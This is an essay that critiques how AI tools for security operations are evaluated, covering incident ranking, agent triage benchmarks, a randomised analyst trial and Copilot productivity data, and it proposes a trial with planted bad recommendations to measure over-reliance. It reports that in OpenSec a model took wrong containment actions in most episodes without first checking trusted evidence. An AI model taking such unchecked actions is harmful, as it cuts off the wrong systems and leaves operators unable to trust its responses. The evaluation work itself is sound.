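*Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) used expert ratings to test the ranking system in Microsoft Defender. The system orders incidents by how urgently an analyst should look at them, but doesn't recommend responses. An incident scores points for features such as the detector that raised the alert, the attack technique and the importance of the machine. Rare features earn more points, and security researchers adjust some of the weights by hand.

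Experts reviewed the full incident queues of 1,000 customer organisations and picked the 20 most urgent incidents in each, without seeing any system's ranking.

| Order of the queue | Precision at ten |
|---|---|
| Random | 9.5% |
| By time | 13.7% |
| By number of alerts | 46.7% |
| By severity | 52.1% |
| Microsoft's system without the hand-set weights | 79.3% |
| Microsoft's full system | 92.8% |

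The system is clearly better than sorting by severity. The hand-set weights account for 13.5 points of its score, and security researchers supplied both those weights and the reference rankings. The paper doesn't report whether the same researchers did both. If the weights and rankings reflect a shared view of what is urgent, part of the 92.8% measures agreement with that view, which a customer might not hold.

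A score on old data can also overstate how well a system performs in live use. On Microsoft's GUIDE dataset, a version without the hand-set weights reached 98.9%, compared with 79.3% on live queues. Freitas and colleagues explain that the dataset predates many of the outside products and custom detectors that now make queues noisier.

### Why more clicks don't prove better decisions

After launch, Freitas and colleagues checked which incidents analysts opened, comparing the system's top ten with the top ten by severity in each of 473,000 daily queues. Analysts opened the alert details of 5.8% more incidents in the system's top ten and viewed those details 17.5% more often. The two lists shared about 80% of their entries. Where they differed, analysts were 56% more likely to open the incidents found only in the system's list.

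But the system's order was the default on the screen. If analysts opened the first ten incidents they saw, the system's picks would get every click, even if it had chosen them at random. Analysts kept the default order in 97.4% of sessions, which could mean that they liked it or that they rarely change defaults. Freitas and colleagues warn that position affects engagement and that the figures are not causal evidence of productivity.

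View counts also don't measure how well analysts handle incidents. An analyst may return to the details five times because the incident is serious or because the screen is confusing. To separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of an incident's position in the list, Microsoft could show the severity order to a random half of its customers. It could then compare how soon each half reached the incidents that independent experts rated urgent, and how much damage followed.

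### Staged attacks

Researchers who stage an attack know what happened, so they can check a system's conclusions against the truth. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, did this at Amazon Web Services. In test cloud accounts, they replayed 129 patterns from real incidents and used a language model to vary them, which produced 794 cases. Their agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms.

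The agent also had to find facts that weren't in the alert, such as which files the attacker opened. Without this requirement, an agent could score well by repeating the alert. The headline figure is that it found 41.9% of these facts, but this equals its result in the best of the four attack categories. The category figures imply an average of about 34%.

Begimher and colleagues compare the agent with experienced analysts, who they estimate catch 85% to 90% of attacks. That estimate comes from operational records, where the analysts worked under time pressure and on different cases from the agent, so the comparison can't show that the agent is better.

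The mix of cases also makes the results look more useful than they would be in most SOCs. Attacks made up 60% of the benchmark, and about 84% of the alerts that the agent labeled as attacks were attacks. If only 1% of alerts were attacks, the same agent would be right about fewer than 4% of the alerts it labeled as attacks.

In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues tested agents on a set of alerts with a smaller share of attacks, 225 out of 1,247. Each agent started with one alert and had to search the logs of a simulated company for evidence. They compared five common ways of organising the work, all using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Some agents made a few searches and answered. Others searched repeatedly, took a majority vote among several investigations, or reviewed their own answers.

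Every approach missed at least 40.4% of the attacks, and the simplest missed the fewest. Reviewing their own work made the agents worse. When one approach reviewed its decisions, it corrected 16 wrong ones but reversed 79 right ones.

Many of the misses followed searches that returned no records. An agent that searched step by step dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records, and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may mean only that the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine. Some attacks also leave few traces and are harder to recognise, which may explain part of the difference.

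This habit is easy to overlook because most alerts are harmless. Across the five approaches, agents that found no records dismissed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attacks, so 82% of those dismissals were correct. A ranked list based on such an investigation could put "keep watching" first because the agent found no evidence, so the screen should state how many searches returned no records.

The researchers' own design, AIDA, requires stronger evidence before it closes an alert. It missed only 3.1% of the attacks and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. But the attacks were very uniform. Two detection rules for failed web requests raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Someone who knew this could have escalated only the alerts from those two rules and caught 97.8% of the attacks, slightly more than AIDA, with no false alarms. A second simulated company had more varied attacks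 but only about 20 attack alerts, and AIDA caught all but one.

Unlike these two benchmarks, *OpenSec* (2026) scores the response, by letting models carry out containment actions in a simulated incident that includes misleading evidence. GPT-5.2 acted in all 40 episodes and took at least one wrong action in 82.5% of them, though with only 40 episodes the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 91%. It had looked up trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5% of its actions. It did identify the real threat, so a test of diagnosis alone would have missed the problem.

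A simulation without operators can show that an action would have cut off the wrong machine, but not whether a person would have approved the action.

### The Cloud Security Alliance trial

Controlled trials include the people who use the system. Apart from Microsoft's phishing trial, the best-known one in a SOC setting is *Beyond the Hype* (2025) by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The association randomly assigned 148 people with varying SOC experience to work with or without an investigation tool from the company Dropzone AI. The group without it used standard Amazon and Microsoft products, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025).

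Everyone investigated the same two alerts, one about access to cloud storage and one about failed logins. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives the share who correctly judged whether further action was needed:

| Alert | With the tool | Without it | Time saved with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | 97% | 68% | 45% |
| Failed logins | 85% | 63% | 61% |

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a customer survey, and the differences are too large to attribute to chance. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the 29-point gap on the first alert is about 18 to 40 points.

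The results cover only two alerts, and another pair might have suited the tool less well. The failed-login alert always came second and may have been harder, which could explain the drop in quality that the association attributes to fatigue. None of the published summaries mentions a case in which the tool was deliberately set up to give a wrong answer, so the trial gives no measure of over-reliance.

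Dropzone AI, a corporate member of the Cloud Security Alliance, supported the project. The Alliance says that the company had no influence on the content and that the Alliance's own analysts handled the data. Its press release doesn't explain how it recruited the participants. If many came through Dropzone's contacts, they may have been unusually keen on AI, and random assignment wouldn't make them typical of analysts elsewhere.

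Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, although about a third of those without the tool were wrong. A manager couldn't have identified the weaker investigations by asking people how sure they were.

### Repair times in live organisations

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that hadn't, using about 95,500 real incidents from March to August 2024. From the third month after adoption, adopters resolved incidents 30% faster than the comparison group's trend would predict.

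The estimate is fragile. The difference was not significant in the first two months, and the p-value for the third was 0.0487, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. That p-value implies a 95% range from almost no saving to about 51%. In one alternative analysis, the saving fell to 23% and was no longer significant.

All three researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. They matched the organisations by industry, country and the Microsoft products they used, but the adopters had chosen to pay for Copilot and had used it at least 200 times. A firm that buys an AI tool may also hire more analysts in the same budget round, and the data can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the extra analysts. Bono and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the organisations that buy Copilot are probably the ones that benefit most from it.

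The outcome measure is also imperfect, because an attacker may still have access after an analyst marks an incident as resolved. The main analysis excluded incidents that took more than 12 hours, but the result was similar with a two-day limit.

Some time saving is plausible, because randomised trials found similar savings. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), also from Microsoft, administrators worked about 30% faster with the tool. But they manage devices and accounts, which rarely involves choosing how to stop an attacker.

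Banstola and colleagues, who had public funding and no product to sell, estimate that their AI Companion saved its three main users at the university 30% to 50% of their time. They based the comparison on the analysts' memories of working by hand. One analyst had guessed about 15 minutes for a usual ticket and took a median of 7.6 with the Companion. Another had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, and took 20.6 with the Companion. Because the analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion, nobody can tell how much time it saved the second analyst, if any.

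### A trial of ranked responses

No published study compares operators who have a ranked list of responses with operators who don't, on incidents where the best response is known. A trial could do so as follows:

1. Stage 16 incidents, some of them false alarms, on a copy of a company network. Run every response option 100 times against each one, resetting the network in between. The average losses identify the best response, and the success rates provide a check on the system's probabilities.
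2. Randomly assign working operators to get no list, an unranked list in shuffled order, or a list ranked by expected cost with outcome probabilities. All of them see the same logs, follow the same playbook and can take the same actions.
3. For four of each operator's incidents, prepare a ranked list with a poor option at the top and a convincing probability beside it. Rotate these errors among the incidents, so that the hardest ones don't always carry them.
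4. Carry out whatever the operator chooses, with someone playing the manager who grants or refuses approval.

The main outcome would be the average regret in each group. The researchers would also record how long operators take to act and any broken rules. Operators would estimate the chance that their chosen response will work, so that the researchers can measure the operators' calibration as well as the system's.

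The trial should separately report operators' choices on the four incidents with planted errors, because it would contain more errors than a good system makes. Suppose the ranked list lowers regret by 6 when its top option is right and raises it by 30 when that option is wrong. With errors in a quarter of incidents, the list raises regret by an average of 3 per incident. With errors in 5%, it would lower regret by an average of 4.2. The break-even error rate is 6 / (6 + 30), or one in six. Separate reporting doesn't fully correct for the extra errors, because operators who meet many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

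If operators did better with the ranked list than with the unranked one, the trial couldn't show whether the order or the probabilities had helped. Adding a fourth group that sees a ranked list without probabilities would separate the two effects.

### How many operators the trial needs

The incidents with planted errors determine the size of the trial, because there are few of them. Suppose operators with an unranked list choose badly on 30% of these incidents and those with a ranked list on 45%. This 15-point difference is about half the effect that false reassurance had in the phishing trial. The number of decisions needed in each group is roughly

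*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, *z*₂ is 0.84. Three groups give three pairs to compare, so the usual 5% risk of a false finding has to be divided by three, which makes *z*₁ 2.39. The formula gives 213 decisions per group.

One operator's four decisions will resemble each other, so they carry less information than four decisions by different people. If the correlation between them is 0.1, which is a guess, the number of decisions needed rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3, to 277. This requires 70 operators per group, or 210 altogether, before allowing for dropouts. At ten minutes an incident, each would work for a little under three hours.

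Microsoft recruited 167 analysts for the phishing trial, so recruiting 210 operators is realistic. Detecting a difference between 30% and 35% would take nearly 600 operators per group, which is probably unrealistic.

### What existing studies already cover

| Part of the trial | Closest existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of people in SOC roles | Bono; Cloud Security Alliance | A choice among responses |
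| Planted errors | Bono | Errors in recommended responses |
| Several screens compared on alerts | Singh and colleagues | A larger group of experienced analysts |
| Ranked and unranked lists | Photo-labelling experiments | Security work and trained operators |
| Responses carried out and scored | *OpenSec* | Human operators |
| Rule violations | The SOCpilot study of AI response plans | Operators who decide whether to follow the plan |
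| Time saved | Bono and colleagues; Cloud Security Alliance | Evidence that the attack stopped |
| Calibration of response probabilities | Tests of AI-written software patches | Responses to live attacks |

The easiest next step may be to test operators in a simulation like the one in *OpenSec*, which already carries out containment actions and marks the wrong ones. Researchers would still have to add the ranked lists and approval rules, and work out the cost of each action.
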